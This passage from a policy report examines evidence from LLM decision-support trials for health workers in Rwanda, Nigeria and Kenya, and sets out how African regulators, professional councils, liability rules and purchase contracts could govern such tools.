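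Using Kinyarwanda instead of English raised the average cost per answer only from 0.35 to 0.44 US cents. LLM companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Kinyarwanda answers used about 30% more tokens.

### A silent trial with no published results

Mostly the same institutions began a silent trial in Rwanda in July 2025. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) explains why. Rwandan CHWs follow preset questions on their phones, which limit what they can record, so they refer some patients unnecessarily and others too late. An LLM that follows the whole conversation might do better.

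In the trial, CHWs record real consultations on their phones. Software transcribes each recording and translates it into English. An LLM then suggests possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and whether to refer the patient, but the CHW never sees these suggestions. According to the trial's protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon and colleagues, 2025), independent general practitioners read the transcripts and judge both the CHW's decisions and the LLM's suggestions. The researchers planned to include 800 consultations, enough to detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points in the share of appropriate referral decisions.

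PATH expected results in September 2025, and the protocol's abstract gave late 2025. The team does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Slow journal review could explain the delay, but other countries considering such a tool still lack evidence of how an LLM handles a real patient's account, which the written test could not provide. A ministry could require researchers to commit to a publication date before it lets them record its patients.

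Even good results would be limited because the doctors read a transcript, which holds more than a clinic note but doesn't show how hard a child is breathing. A study in Nigeria tested whether it matters if the judge has seen the patient.

### Two clinics in Kano

Abaluck and colleagues tested LLM advice for CHEWs at two private clinics run by EHA Clinics in Kano city, from January to May 2025. Each of the 660 patients first saw one of 21 CHEWs, who wrote a care plan, received the LLM's comments on it and could revise it. For ethical reasons, the CHEWs did not treat anyone. The patient next saw a physician, who started afresh, made a separate plan and provided the care. Patients with relevant symptoms were also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, including tests the physician had not ordered.

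After the results came back, the physician rated the CHEW's two plans without being told which one followed the LLM's advice. For the first few weeks, the EMR always showed the original plan first because of a fault, so the analysis of these ratings includes only the roughly 450 later patients.

The CHEWs took the advice seriously. They changed the tests they would order for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescription for 54%. After 95% of consultations, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. The physicians and the laboratory found much less improvement:

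| Measure | Original plan | Plan after LLM advice | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 64.2% | 63.3% | No |
| Plans missing a diagnosis | 42.6% | 42.6% | No |
| Plans missing a needed medicine | 38.3% | 35.8% | Yes |
| Plans missing care instructions | 41.1% | 38.9% | Yes |
| Clinically useless tests, per 100 patients | 8.0 | 10.2 | Yes |
| Unproductive malaria tests, per 100 patients | 52.2 | 48.3 | Yes |
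| Unproductive urinary infection tests, per 100 patients | 7.1 | 10.7 | Yes |
| Unproductive anaemia tests, per 100 patients | 8.2 | 13.4 | Yes |
| Wrong treatment for these three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% | No |

The first five rows are the physicians' ratings. An "unproductive" test is one ordered for a patient who had no relevant symptoms or tested negative.

The LLM's true effect on errors probably lies between a fall of four percentage points and a rise of two, so the study rules out a large improvement in this setting. The LLM may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, but the evidence for that is weak.

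LLM advice led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, but only one of each was positive. It also led to the removal of 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. The CHEW dropped that test by mistake. The LLM had advised confirming that the test was positive before treating, but the CHEW deleted the test and kept the malaria medicine.

The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to classify whether each suggestion would bring the CHEW's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would bring it closer, 35% would move it further away, and the rest were unclear. The CHEWs followed 37% of the suggestions that would bring their plans closer and 34% of those that would move them further away. On this measure, they could hardly tell helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones. The Kenyan officers did better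 with red alerts, but a panel had judged those alerts for safety, while the CHEWs' suggestions were judged by agreement with one physician.

Incomplete notes explain only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's record of the patient's symptoms instead of the CHEW's, its advice on tests improved, but the LLM still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

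The CHEWs' reports were an unreliable measure of LLM errors. They reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of consultations, but in exit surveys 10 of 18 said the LLM had made errors. The researchers suspect that CHEWs underreported errors during the study because each report required a written explanation. A clinic that wants staff to report AI errors should make the form very short.

### Why a plan can look better on paper

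Three academic physicians in Kano also reviewed plans for 59 of the patients, with two reading each case. They had the notes and test results but had not met the patients. They judged that LLM advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The physicians who had examined the same patients recorded a fall of four points, from 93%, which could easily be due to chance.

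With so few patients, the gap between 16 points and four is uncertain. The gap was wider on which plan would do less harm, with the academic reviewers clearly favouring the revised plans and the treating physicians leaning slightly towards the originals. The researchers had picked these 59 cases because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big change between the two plans, so the reviewers' preference can't be generalised to all 660 patients.

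Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. Suppose a woman comes in with a headache and a reading of 165/100, and the CHEW plans only paracetamol. The LLM suggests blood pressure medicine, and the CHEW adds it. A reviewer would see this as correcting a serious omission. But the physician may have learned that she already has the tablets at home and stopped taking them because they made her dizzy. If so, the revised plan would not lower her blood pressure.

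The academic reviewers could still be right. They had more training, and treating high blood pressure prevents later strokes that a physician treating a headache would not see. Agreement with the treating physician is also an imperfect standard, because the physicians failed to order a test for about nine in ten of the patients whom the study's own tests found to have anaemia. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure patients' blood pressure months later, as the Lesotho trial did.

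The study does show that a panel reading notes can reach a different verdict from a doctor in the room. This matters for other results too. At Penda, physicians who read only notes found fewer treatment errors when clinicians had AI Consult, but outcomes were not clearly better in the later trial. The scores from Rwanda also come entirely from written answers, as do those from mDoc, a Nigerian health organisation. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) compared health workers' answers with and without an LLM. Reviews of notes and written answers are cheap and good at catching wrong doses, so institutes should keep doing them. But before a tool goes into wide use, a second clinician should also examine some of the patients.

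The World Bank's version of the Nigerian study concludes that LLM support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is reasonable given the results, but they come from one LLM, two private clinics and the dry season, when malaria is rare. Newer models may give better advice, but the study gives less reason to expect CHEWs to get better at choosing which advice to follow.

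### Who should do the checking

Penda's quality team audited 100 early answers from the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe. An outside panel later found harmful advice in 7.8% of the records it reviewed. One of Penda's 100 cases had too little documentation to rate, so the team scored 99. If 7.8% of answers were harmful by the team's standard, the chance of 99 clean ones would be

(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

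or about 3 in 10,000. Bad luck in choosing the sample is therefore not a credible explanation. It becomes more credible if the team's standard was stricter about what counted as harm:

| What counts as harmful | Rate in the panel's review | Chance of 99 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful recommendation | 7.8% | 0.03% |
| Major concerns only | 2.5% | 8% |
| Major concerns, if half were omissions and did not count | 1.2% | 30% |

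The team and the panel defined harm differently. Korom and colleagues describe a scale from 1, for actively harmful answers, to 5, for outstanding ones. The team gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a neutral 3. The panel had a separate question about harm, and its definition included leaving out an important diagnosis, which accounted for about a third of the answers it judged harmful.

The two groups may also have read different kinds of answers. The panel read only the several-paragraph reviews, which have more room for a bad recommendation. Penda chose its cases at random, and clinicians mostly asked for short summaries, so most of the answers it read were probably short.

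The difference in dates between the audit and the panel's records matters less. The audit took place early in the tool's use, which began in February 2024, and the panel's records run from July to September. The audit may have covered a model older than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but an older model is unlikely to have been safer.

None of the raters was fully independent of Penda. Penda's quality team was checking a tool that its employer had built and wanted to improve. Even honest people in that position can give a doubtful answer a 3. The panel was more independent, but Agweyu and colleagues report that Penda's human resources department recruited the panel's 30 doctors through a job advert, and that two of the four people who set the scoring standard worked at Penda. Penda's quality team also checked whether any patient had come to harm.

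A small study could separate the effect of the raters from that of the definitions, which the available evidence can't do. Penda's team and a panel hired by a research institute would score the same 200 answers, using the same definition of harm and without seeing each other's scores. If the two groups agreed, clinics could do more of their own auditing and use outside reviewers only for occasional checks.

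Even a completely independent audit of 99 answers would have been too small, because the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3% if the audit found none. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024, so a 3% rate would have meant about 1,100 harmful answers in three months.

### Why rare harms need such large trials

In the live trial of AI Consult, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital, out of about 4,700 in each. If the tool prevented a quarter of these events, researchers would expect about 17 in the control group and 13 in the AI group. But chance alone typically shifts a count by about its square root, which for 17 is roughly four. A trial of this size could therefore easily miss a reduction or increase of a quarter in deaths and admissions, or even show the reverse.

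Adding patients makes the effect easier to detect because the expected difference between the groups grows faster than the uncertainty in it. With about 63,000 patients in each group, the expected counts are roughly 232 and 176. The difference is 56, and its uncertainty (the square root of the sum of the two counts) is about 20. A difference 2.8 times the uncertainty gives the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would therefore need about 125,000 patients in total, or about 190,000 with its own allowance for patients who share a clinical officer.

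This fits the estimate of more than 100,000 that Agweyu and colleagues report. After the safety board's first meeting, PATH hired two independent academics to work out how much larger the trial would have to be to study deaths and admissions. Those involved then decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and practical difficulty.

At the trial's pace of 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, enrolling 190,000 would take more than four years, and the model would be obsolete before the results came out. The main obstacle is the time it takes to ask each patient for consent and phone them twice afterwards. Penda's clinics see enough people, over 1,000 a day, to reach 190,000 visits in about six months. If a country could link clinic visits to hospital and death records, it would avoid most of the phone calls. Several institutes could also run the same trial in different countries and pool their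 results.

### Checking a sample every month

Monitoring can show when a tool gets worse after an update, but it can't replace a large trial. As with the Nigerian hotline, checking every answer would be too expensive. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 CHWs asked one question per working day, expert review would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 they paid for each assessment.

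The programme could afford to review a random sample of answers. Reviewing 500 a month at the full $9.17 each would cost about $55,000 a year. If 2% of answers are normally harmful, reviewers would find about 10 a month. If an update tripled the rate, they would find about 30, an increase too large to be due to chance. The programme would still need incident reports to detect rarer errors.

LLMs could also do some of the reviewing. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares human and LLM ratings of the Rwandan questions and answers. An institute that uses an LLM judge should regularly have doctors score some of the same answers, including ones the judge has passed, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the tool.

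### The people and organisations behind the tests

Testing already involves many kinds of African organisation:

| Organisation | What it is | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| KEMRI-Wellcome Trust Research Programme | Kenyan medical research programme | Led the review of Penda's records and the live trial |
| Keprecon | Nairobi research organisation | Helped coordinate the live trial and supplied research assistants |
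| Digital Umuganda | Rwandan AI and data company | Built the app and language software for the question study; partner in the silent trial |
| University of Global Health Equity | Rwandan university, founded by the non-profit Partners In Health | Research partner in the silent trial |
| Rwanda Biomedical Centre | Government health agency | Helped recruit CHWs; holds the full set of questions |
| Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda | Technology policy centre | Helped manage the question study; handles requests for the data |
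| EHA Clinics | Nigerian clinic group | Hosted the Kano study |
| Bayero University and Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital | Nigerian university and hospital | Provided the academic reviewers in Kano |

Makerere University's AI Health Lab in Uganda has experience with imaging through its work with partners on guided ultrasound. A lab that helps develop a tool needs an outside check, as Penda did. Institutes could review each other's tools, for example by having Kenyan doctors score Ugandan scans.

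The early steps require people whom most countries already have. Besides the community health workers, the Rwandan question study employed six nurses, trained for two days, to screen the questions, ten linguists, 20 clinicians to write answers and six to evaluate them. Based on the fees Rutunda and colleagues report, the screening, language work and clinicians' answers cost roughly $30,000 to $40,000, excluding the evaluators, software and researchers' salaries. A health ministry could afford to build such a question bank in its main languages.

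Live trials need people with scarcer skills, who can design the randomisation, estimate how many patients are needed, write the analysis plan and allow for patients who share a clinician. In the Kenyan trial, one analyst from KEMRI-Wellcome did this work with two from the University of Birmingham. In the Nigerian study, only one of the five authors worked for an African organisation. Workshops of a day or two can teach nurses to screen questions, but trial statisticians need years of study and then a series of real trials to work on. Funders could help by making an African statistician the lead analyst on each grant, with the foreign partner checking the work, because an institute that only recruits the patients will be no better able to run the next trial alone.

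### Who pays and who chooses the questions

One grant from the Gates Foundation, an American charity, paid for both the Rwandan question study and the Kenyan trial. Another Gates grant and the World Bank paid for the Nigerian study. PATH, an American non-profit, led the Rwandan silent trial, one of three trials of LLM support in African primary care that it was running with partners. France is also involved, through a project that Expertise France's *AI-CHW Rwanda* describes as an AI platform to train and supervise all of Rwanda's CHWs. If one or two of these funders changed their priorities, much of the testing could stop.

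The Gates Foundation, which funds tests of AI health tools, also has a stake in their rollout. The Borgen Project reports that in January 2026 the foundation announced a joint investment of $50 million with OpenAI to bring AI tools to primary care workers. OpenAI made the model that the Kenyan trial tested.

There is little sign so far that foreign funding has distorted results. The Kenyan trial was published even though it found no clear benefit to patients, as was the Nigerian study, which found little or no improvement in care. The Kenyan and Rwandan reports state that the funder had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Without foreign money, these studies would probably not have been done, and ministries would have had only the developers' own claims to rely on.

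Funders probably have more influence over which questions are studied. The Kenyan and Nigerian studies both compared AI with no AI. A ministry with a fixed budget would also want to compare it with other ways to spend the money. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both the quality of care and patients' health. A physician costs far more than an LLM, so the LLM might still be better value, but trials that test only one of them can't settle this. Rule-based tools, such as the one that sharply reduced antibiotic prescribing in Rwanda, would be another useful comparison. African ministries could pay a share of each trial's cost in return for choosing one of the comparison groups.

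Dependence on AI companies is harder to reduce. Meditron-70B, whose code anyone can download, was the weakest of the five models, and Digital Umuganda ran it on rented Google servers. Newer open models would probably do better, but an institute would still have to pay for computing power and staff to run them. The company behind a commercial model decides when to replace it, and the institute then has to test again.

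Researchers have published 524 of Rwanda's questions, so any company can now train a model on them. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre holds the remaining 4,900 or so and releases them only to researchers who offer the country something of fair value in return. As long as these questions stay private, the centre can use them to test each new model on material that wasn't in its training data. Generating a model's answers to all of them would cost about $20, and having doctors assess 500 of those answers would cost about $4,600 at the study's rates, so Rwanda could afford to repeat the test whenever a company changes its model.

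## Regulators, professional councils and the power to withdraw a tool

A clinic can switch off a faulty AI tool for its own staff, but a regulator can order every clinic to stop using it, if the law gives it that power and it has people who know when to use it. It also has to decide beforehand which tools may enter the market and on what terms:

| Task | Example with a decision support tool | Who can do it |
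|---|---|---|
| Decide whether it is a medical device | Read the developer's statement of what the tool is for | Lawyer and clinician |
| Read the evidence | Notice that a trial measured notes but not patients' health | Clinician and trial statistician |
| Set conditions | Bar advice on newborns until someone has tested it | Clinician who knows the staff who will use the tool |
| Learn of harm | Spot the same wrong dose in reports from three clinics | Safety officer who can read software logs |
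| Handle updates | Compare the new model's answers with the old one's | Software engineer and clinician |
| Order withdrawal | Reach every clinic that uses the tool, and plan for patients who depend on it | Lawyer and inspectors |

Medicines regulators already employ lawyers, inspectors and safety officers, but engineers who can judge a machine learning model are probably harder to hire because software companies pay more. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board uses a nine-member committee of external experts to assess technical files, evaluate trials and support corrections to devices already in use, according to Ireri and Omondi (2026), in *Regulatory Updates*.

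### When software counts as a medical device

Apiko and Musoni cite an analysis of device laws in 12 African countries that found no mention of AI, but the gap is smaller than this suggests because a device law can cover AI without naming it. South Africa's law counts software, including an AI tool, as a medical device if its purpose is medical. *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), guidance from the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), treats a general-purpose LLM as outside the definition until a developer adapts it to a medical purpose, for example with an instruction prompt. On that reasoning, GPT-4o inside AI Consult is part of a medical device, but the same model answering a mother's question through ChatGPT is not.

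Device regulation can therefore fail to protect patients who have nobody to check a chatbot's answers. *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Kenya's board is drafting its rules partly because so many people take medical advice from chatbots. Those rules may still not reach a foreign company that declares its chatbot unfit for medical use.

Once a tool counts as a device, the regulator decides how closely to examine it. Nigeria and Rwanda use the same grid, taken from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Category IV is the riskiest:

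| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A tool that covers several conditions takes the category of the most serious one. AI Consult comments on conditions from colds to meningitis, so it belongs in the top row, but it could be in category II, III or IV depending on how the developer describes it. A developer who wants an easier review has a reason to write that the tool "informs". The assessor should look at how the tool behaves in the clinic, because a red alert that stops the officer from continuing does more than inform.

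### Permission to study and permission to sell

Korom and colleagues name five Kenyan bodies that approved Penda's 2025 study or advised on it:

| Body | Its usual concern |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Health | National health policy |
| Digital Health Agency | Health software and data |
| Nairobi County | Health services in the county |
| Ethics committee of AMREF Health Africa, a Nairobi-based charity | Risks to patients, and their consent |
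| National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation | Permission to do research in Kenya |

A Nairobi County employee co-wrote the study, so the county was involved in both the study and its approval. The five approving bodies let Penda study AI Consult in its own clinics for a few months while a team monitored the results, but they were not deciding whether the tool was fit for sale.

Penda had also used the first version in ordinary care since February 2024. Penda developed the tool with its EMR supplier for its own clinics, so a law that covers only sales would not cover it. *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024), from the national food and drug agency, NAFDAC, is broader and forbids anyone to make, sell or use an unregistered device.

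The Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) set separate requirements for trial permits and sales certificates. A researcher who wants to run a trial needs ethical clearance, insurance for the participants and consent forms in English, French and Kinyarwanda. A company that wants to sell has to show how well its software performs in the people it is meant for, open its development process to inspection and submit a monitoring plan. The sales certificate lasts five years and covers patients whom no research team is following, whereas the trial permit protects a known group.

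A regulator also has to decide how much benefit to require. SAHPRA expects clinical evaluation to confirm that an AI device improves patients' outcomes in real-world conditions. AI Consult might not pass, because its trial did not show that it reduced treatment failure. A strict assessor would refuse the tool, but another might accept it on condition that Penda keeps measuring outcomes. Conditional acceptance seems more sensible, because the tool is cheap and may have a real benefit that was too small for the trial to detect.

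### Five countries in late 2026

| Country | Regulator | Guidance on medical software | Before sale | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | SAHPRA | September 2025, on AI specifically | Company licence with a list of devices | Incident reports; SAHPRA can suspend or revoke authorisation |
| Kenya | Pharmacy and Poisons Board | April 2026, probably still a draft | Proof of safety and accuracy, stricter for riskier tools | Developer keeps monitoring |
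| Nigeria | NAFDAC | July 2024, with no mention of AI | Registration within 120 working days | NAFDAC can suspend or revoke the certificate |
| Rwanda | Rwanda FDA | June 2025, with an effective date of December 2025 | Registration within nine months | Serious harm reported within 10 days; Rwanda FDA can suspend or cancel registration |
| Ghana | Ghana FDA | December 2017 | Registration | Local agent monitors the device and handles recalls |

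South Africa has the most detailed thinking on LLMs but does not yet assess most products. allAfrica's *Medical Devices Aren't Regulated in SA, but That Is Set to Change* reports that more than 2,500 companies hold licences, while over 200,000 kinds of device are in use. SAHPRA says every AI device needs its authorisation. Product registration has not begun, so this seems to mean that the company needs a licence and has to list the device. Revoking that licence might also stop the company's other products, so SAHPRA's power to order a correction or recall is probably more useful against a single faulty tool.

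SAHPRA is testing its approach to registration with a study of 32 products for HIV and tuberculosis, including X-ray devices. Accredited outside bodies will assess the products, as in Europe, and SAHPRA will use their findings to make its decision. This means SAHPRA doesn't have to hire an expert on every kind of device, but it still needs staff who can tell a thorough assessment from a poor one.

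Accounts conflict on whether Kenya's rules are in force. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called the board's guideline draft guidance on 16 April. The Star (2026) reported on 22 April that the board had published it and that the rules now applied, but Ngugi described the board as still drafting in May. The Star also quotes Paulyne Wairimu, the board's lead on medical devices, as saying that the board has hired new experts and is recruiting more.

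Some of the requirements she describes suit image-reading tools better than LLM tools. They require developers to train their models on Kenyan data, store data in Kenya and not share it with third parties. Penda did not train GPT-4o, and its EMR sends each visit's de-identified notes to a model run by an American company. Taken literally, the rule on third parties would ban AI Consult and most tools like it. The board could instead require local testing and a contract that limits what the model's owner may do with the notes.

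Nigeria's guideline has a similar problem. It lists sensitivity, specificity and odds ratios for clinical validation. The first two suit software that classifies an X-ray as showing tuberculosis or not, but they don't measure how often an LLM recommends a dangerous dose within a longer answer. NAFDAC could also ask for that figure without a new law.

Rwanda's guideline covers more of what goes wrong in clinics. Developers have to consider alert fatigue and whether users rely on the tool too much or too little, and two assessors review each application. However, the copy on the regulator's website has no signatures and only a placeholder for the document number, so its legal status is uncertain. The guideline also requires applicants to deliver the software to head office on a disk drive. A developer who rents a commercial LLM could submit the interface and the instructions but not the model,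 which runs on another company's servers.

Ghana FDA's *Guideline for Registration of Software as Medical Device* (2017) predates LLM tools, but it usefully requires a foreign company to appoint a Ghanaian agent to watch for defects and handle recalls, which gives officials someone in the country to contact. The guideline also notes that software can spread in many copies beyond the manufacturer's control. A regulator can stop a cloud-based tool everywhere with one order to the company that runs it, but an app that works offline, like the one in Lesotho, may keep giving the same advice until each tablet next connects.

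There is little public information about how many people in these agencies can assess software. Their guidelines and announcements name no AI health tool that the agencies have approved, refused or withdrawn, so there is no case to show how well their powers work.

### Model updates and reports of harm

Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could easily replace the underlying model. This helps a clinic that wants a cheaper or better model, but the tool can then change completely between inspections. In Rwanda, a change to the clinical algorithm needs approval in advance, a change that affects performance but not purpose may need only a notification, and a cosmetic change goes into the developer's records. Switching to another LLM would almost certainly need approval. Rewording the model's instructions might too, since a few words can alter which patients trigger a red alert.

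SAHPRA advises companies to lock the version of an algorithm when they first get a licence and to report any change that could affect safety. It is also considering change plans agreed in advance, which the American regulator developed. Under such a plan, a company describes the updates it expects and the tests each must pass, and can then make those updates without a new application. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, supports these plans but has not yet written them into law, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*.

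In Rwanda, such a plan could require developers to test each new model on the CHW questions that the Rwanda Biomedical Centre keeps private, which should take weeks instead of months. The plan would also need to cover what happens if a new model fails. Rwanda FDA wants developers to be able to return to an earlier version, but they can't if the LLM company has retired it, so they may have to switch the tool off.

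Reporting rules also need to account for the many small errors LLMs make. Rwanda FDA counts any incorrect output that "misguides clinical decisions" as an adverse event. Judging by the review of AI Consult's first version, that rule could have produced about 1,700 reports from Penda in three months. The number might have been somewhat lower, because the reviewed visits all involved the tool's longest answers. A small agency could not investigate that many reports one by one. It would learn more from individual reports of serious harm and a monthly error rate based on a random sample.

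SAHPRA suggests that manufacturers also track cases in which clinicians rejected a tool's advice out of concern. A cluster of such rejections could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. SAHPRA's *Contact Details for Guideline No. SAHPGL-MD-03 Medical Device vigilance* (2026) lists where companies should send reports of corrections and recalls.

### Relying on another regulator

A small regulator can avoid much of this work through reliance, or basing its decision on another regulator's assessment. Rwanda offers a shorter review for software that WHO has prequalified or a recognised foreign regulator has approved, if the product is the same and meets a local health need. Kenya has three reliance routes, and immediate recognition is the quickest. Muchangi (2025) reports in The Star that a five-year health agreement also commits Kenya to accepting some US Food and Drug Administration decisions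 by December 2026.

For AI devices in its two highest risk classes, SAHPRA asks for proof of approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or WHO prequalification. A Johannesburg start-up making such a device for South African clinics would therefore first need WHO prequalification or approval in a market where it may have no customers. Developers of LLM tools who can't meet a requirement can ask SAHPRA whether the best available information is acceptable. The local assessment bodies in SAHPRA's registration study could offer a more predictable route.

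Foreign approval is also weaker evidence when patients differ. Suppose a regulator abroad approved an X-ray reader that flags 90% of people with tuberculosis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. With invented numbers for 1,000 people in each setting:

| | Hospital abroad | Village screening | Village screening with twice the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 200 | 10 | 10 |
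| Correctly flagged | 180 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 | 198 |
| Flagged people who have tuberculosis | 69% | 8% | 4% |

In the village, most flagged people are healthy because the disease is rarer there, even if the software works as well as it did abroad. The last column shows what could happen if the software also wrongly flags scars from old infections. A health worker who heard that the tool is "90% accurate" might start treatment because of a flag, when the right response is a sputum test.

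The local regulator could accept the foreign assessment of the code and its security, then ask for a test on local scans. About 300 scans from people without tuberculosis would be enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within three or four percentage points. SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2026) allows this, since the regulator can always request more information. For an LLM tool, the equivalent test would use local questions in the languages that health workers use.

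Continental bodies could share the work, but have done little on AI. Apiko and Musoni report that the African Medical Devices Forum, which has worked since 2012 to align countries' device rules, had issued no guidance on clinical AI by September 2025. Wairimu chairs the forum, so Kenya's guideline could become a model for other countries. In 2023, the African Union's public health agency (Africa CDC) and its development agency set up a committee to harmonise rules for laboratory tests. The new African Medicines Agency is one of their partners.

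These bodies could review AI tools jointly. If one review takes eight weeks of an expert's time, 20 countries working separately would need 160 weeks of expert time. A joint review followed by a one-week local check in each country would need 28 weeks. South Africa already works with a continental programme to review mpox tests, because South Africa supplies many of the tests other countries use. WHO's African office could help ministries apply WHO's framework for evaluating AI devices, and Africa CDC could circulate warnings when a country finds a fault. Each government would still have to issue its own order to withdraw the tool.

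### What professional councils ask of clinicians

Regulators deal with companies and products, while professional councils can discipline the people who use those products. The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) published its first ethical guidelines on AI, Booklet 20, in late 2025. They apply to all medical practitioners registered with the council, according to the law firm Bowmans' summary, *Updates to the Health Professions Council ethical guidelines* (2025). The news site Medical Brief reports that practitioners must make the final decision themselves, cannot pass responsibility to an algorithm and may use only validated tools.

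The last duty is hard to fulfil alone. A doctor in a rural clinic can't validate an LLM, and SAHPRA does not yet keep a register of approved products. The council and the regulator could solve this together by publishing a list of tools with the evidence for each and the patients it covers.

In *Making AI usable, useful and safe*, Hitzeroth gives more practical advice on behalf of the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors in legal disputes. Hitzeroth advises clinicians to ask for training on a tool's limits and how it reaches its output. They should reject output they believe is wrong, and should not defer to the AI to avoid blame. Hitzeroth also passes on a recommendation that clinicians use AI only within their existing expertise and otherwise ask a human colleague.

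That rule makes sense in a hospital with specialists nearby. In much of African primary care, AI is introduced because the health worker lacks the expertise and has no colleague to ask. The Lesotho CHWs who treated high blood pressure would have broken the rule, and their patients did better than those referred to a health facility. For workers like them, a fairer duty is to stay within the tool's limits, measure carefully and refer patients it does not cover. A ministry would have to write that duty into their job descriptions, because lay CHWs usually answer to no professional council.

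South Africa's data protection law generally forbids leaving decisions with serious consequences for a person to software alone. A clinician who approves the software's every suggestion without reading it might not count as a human decision-maker, so a clinic needs evidence that its staff assess the suggestions.

### Who is liable

Negligence generally turns on whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same position. There seems to be little African case law that applies this to AI. If it carries over, a patient who comes to harm might have a claim in these situations:

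| | The advice was sound | The advice was unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Unlikely, unless something else went wrong | Against the clinician if a competent colleague would have noticed the error; perhaps also against the clinic or developer |
| Clinician ignored it | Against the clinician if a competent colleague would have acted on it | Unlikely, unless the clinician's own plan was also poor |

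The standard of care depends on the clinician's training. A court might expect a doctor to notice that an infant's gentamicin dose is three times too high, but excuse a community health worker who followed an app that a ministry had told its staff to use. The stronger claim would then be against whoever chose or built the app.

An officer who mistakenly ignores a red alert leaves a time-stamped record of it in the software log, whereas one who follows bad advice can show that it came from the software. Fear of blame therefore pushes clinicians to accept the software's advice, even when they have good reason to object. If officers record why they overruled an alert, the log can be used to defend them as well as to blame them.

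Patients may find the developer the hardest party to sue. Penda runs its own tool, so its patients could sue a Kenyan company. A patient whose clinic rents a tool from abroad might have to sue in a foreign court. Professional councils can't help, because they have authority only over the practitioners they register. Legislators could make developers liable without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance. That would get compensation to patients sooner, but it would raise costs for small African developers more than for large foreign ones.

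### Do rules that nobody can enforce help?

Critics of new regulation can point to South Africa, where the regulator, SAHPRA, has had legal power over all medical devices since 2017 but still does not assess most of them. At 1,000 reviews a year, it would need 200 years to assess the existing devices. Unenforced rules can even make people less careful. allAfrica quotes Kirsten de Klerk, who chairs the group SA Diabetes Advocacy, as saying that many people assume a device on sale has passed official tests. Members of the diabetes community have told her of life-threatening situations caused by inaccurate glucose monitors.

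Registration also makes honest developers wait. Rwanda allows nine months for it, which is longer than some LLMs stay current. Whether the delay harms patients depends on whether the tool works. Penda sees about 270,000 visits in nine months. By the trial's adjusted estimate, withholding AI Consult for that long would mean about 1,350 more treatment failures, most of them minor, but the plausible range runs from 3,500 more failures to 270 fewer. The objection to delay is strongest for tools with proven benefits, and few LLM tools have any yet.

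Requiring incident reports avoids most of the delay caused by full review before sale. Penda's staff filed about three incident reports per 10,000 visits. At that rate, a country with 10 million AI-assisted visits a year would receive about 3,000 reports, which three or four full-time employees could review at two hours each. The regulator would also need a list of the clinics using each tool and the power to halt a tool's use quickly. It could then reserve full review before sale for the riskiest products, such as software that starts or changes treatment without a clinician.

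A duty to report still depends on people being willing to report, and a company has little reason to volunteer bad news if no inspector ever checks. Purchase contracts can supply the missing incentive, because a buyer can stop paying without waiting for a new law or a court. A ministry's contract could require the supplier to:

- give 30 days' notice of any change of model, and let the ministry test it first;
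- report serious harm to the clinic and the regulator within 10 days;
- keep a record of what each user typed and saw, and which version was running;
- switch off the tool, or one of its functions, on the day the ministry asks;
- accept claims in local courts and carry insurance.

A lawyer, a clinician and an engineer could write these terms in a few weeks, and every public hospital could reuse them. Checking that the supplier complies takes more work, but a ministry could start by requesting the records of 50 random visits and asking the supplier to switch the tool off once as a drill.

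Contracts don't cover a chatbot that a nurse opens on a private phone, and a clinic that gets a tool free from a donor has no payment to withhold. Small buyers also have little bargaining power. At 4 US cents per patient and 1,000 patients a day, Penda's LLM bill would be about $15,000 a year, too little to make a large AI company change its standard terms. A ministry or a group of clinic chains buying together would have a better chance.

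## Whether capacity must come before national rollout

Governments are now adopting AI tools on a larger scale than any clinic chain could, often as gifts. Each government has to decide whether to put trained staff, good records and a working regulator in place before the tools spread or as they spread.

### The rollouts under way

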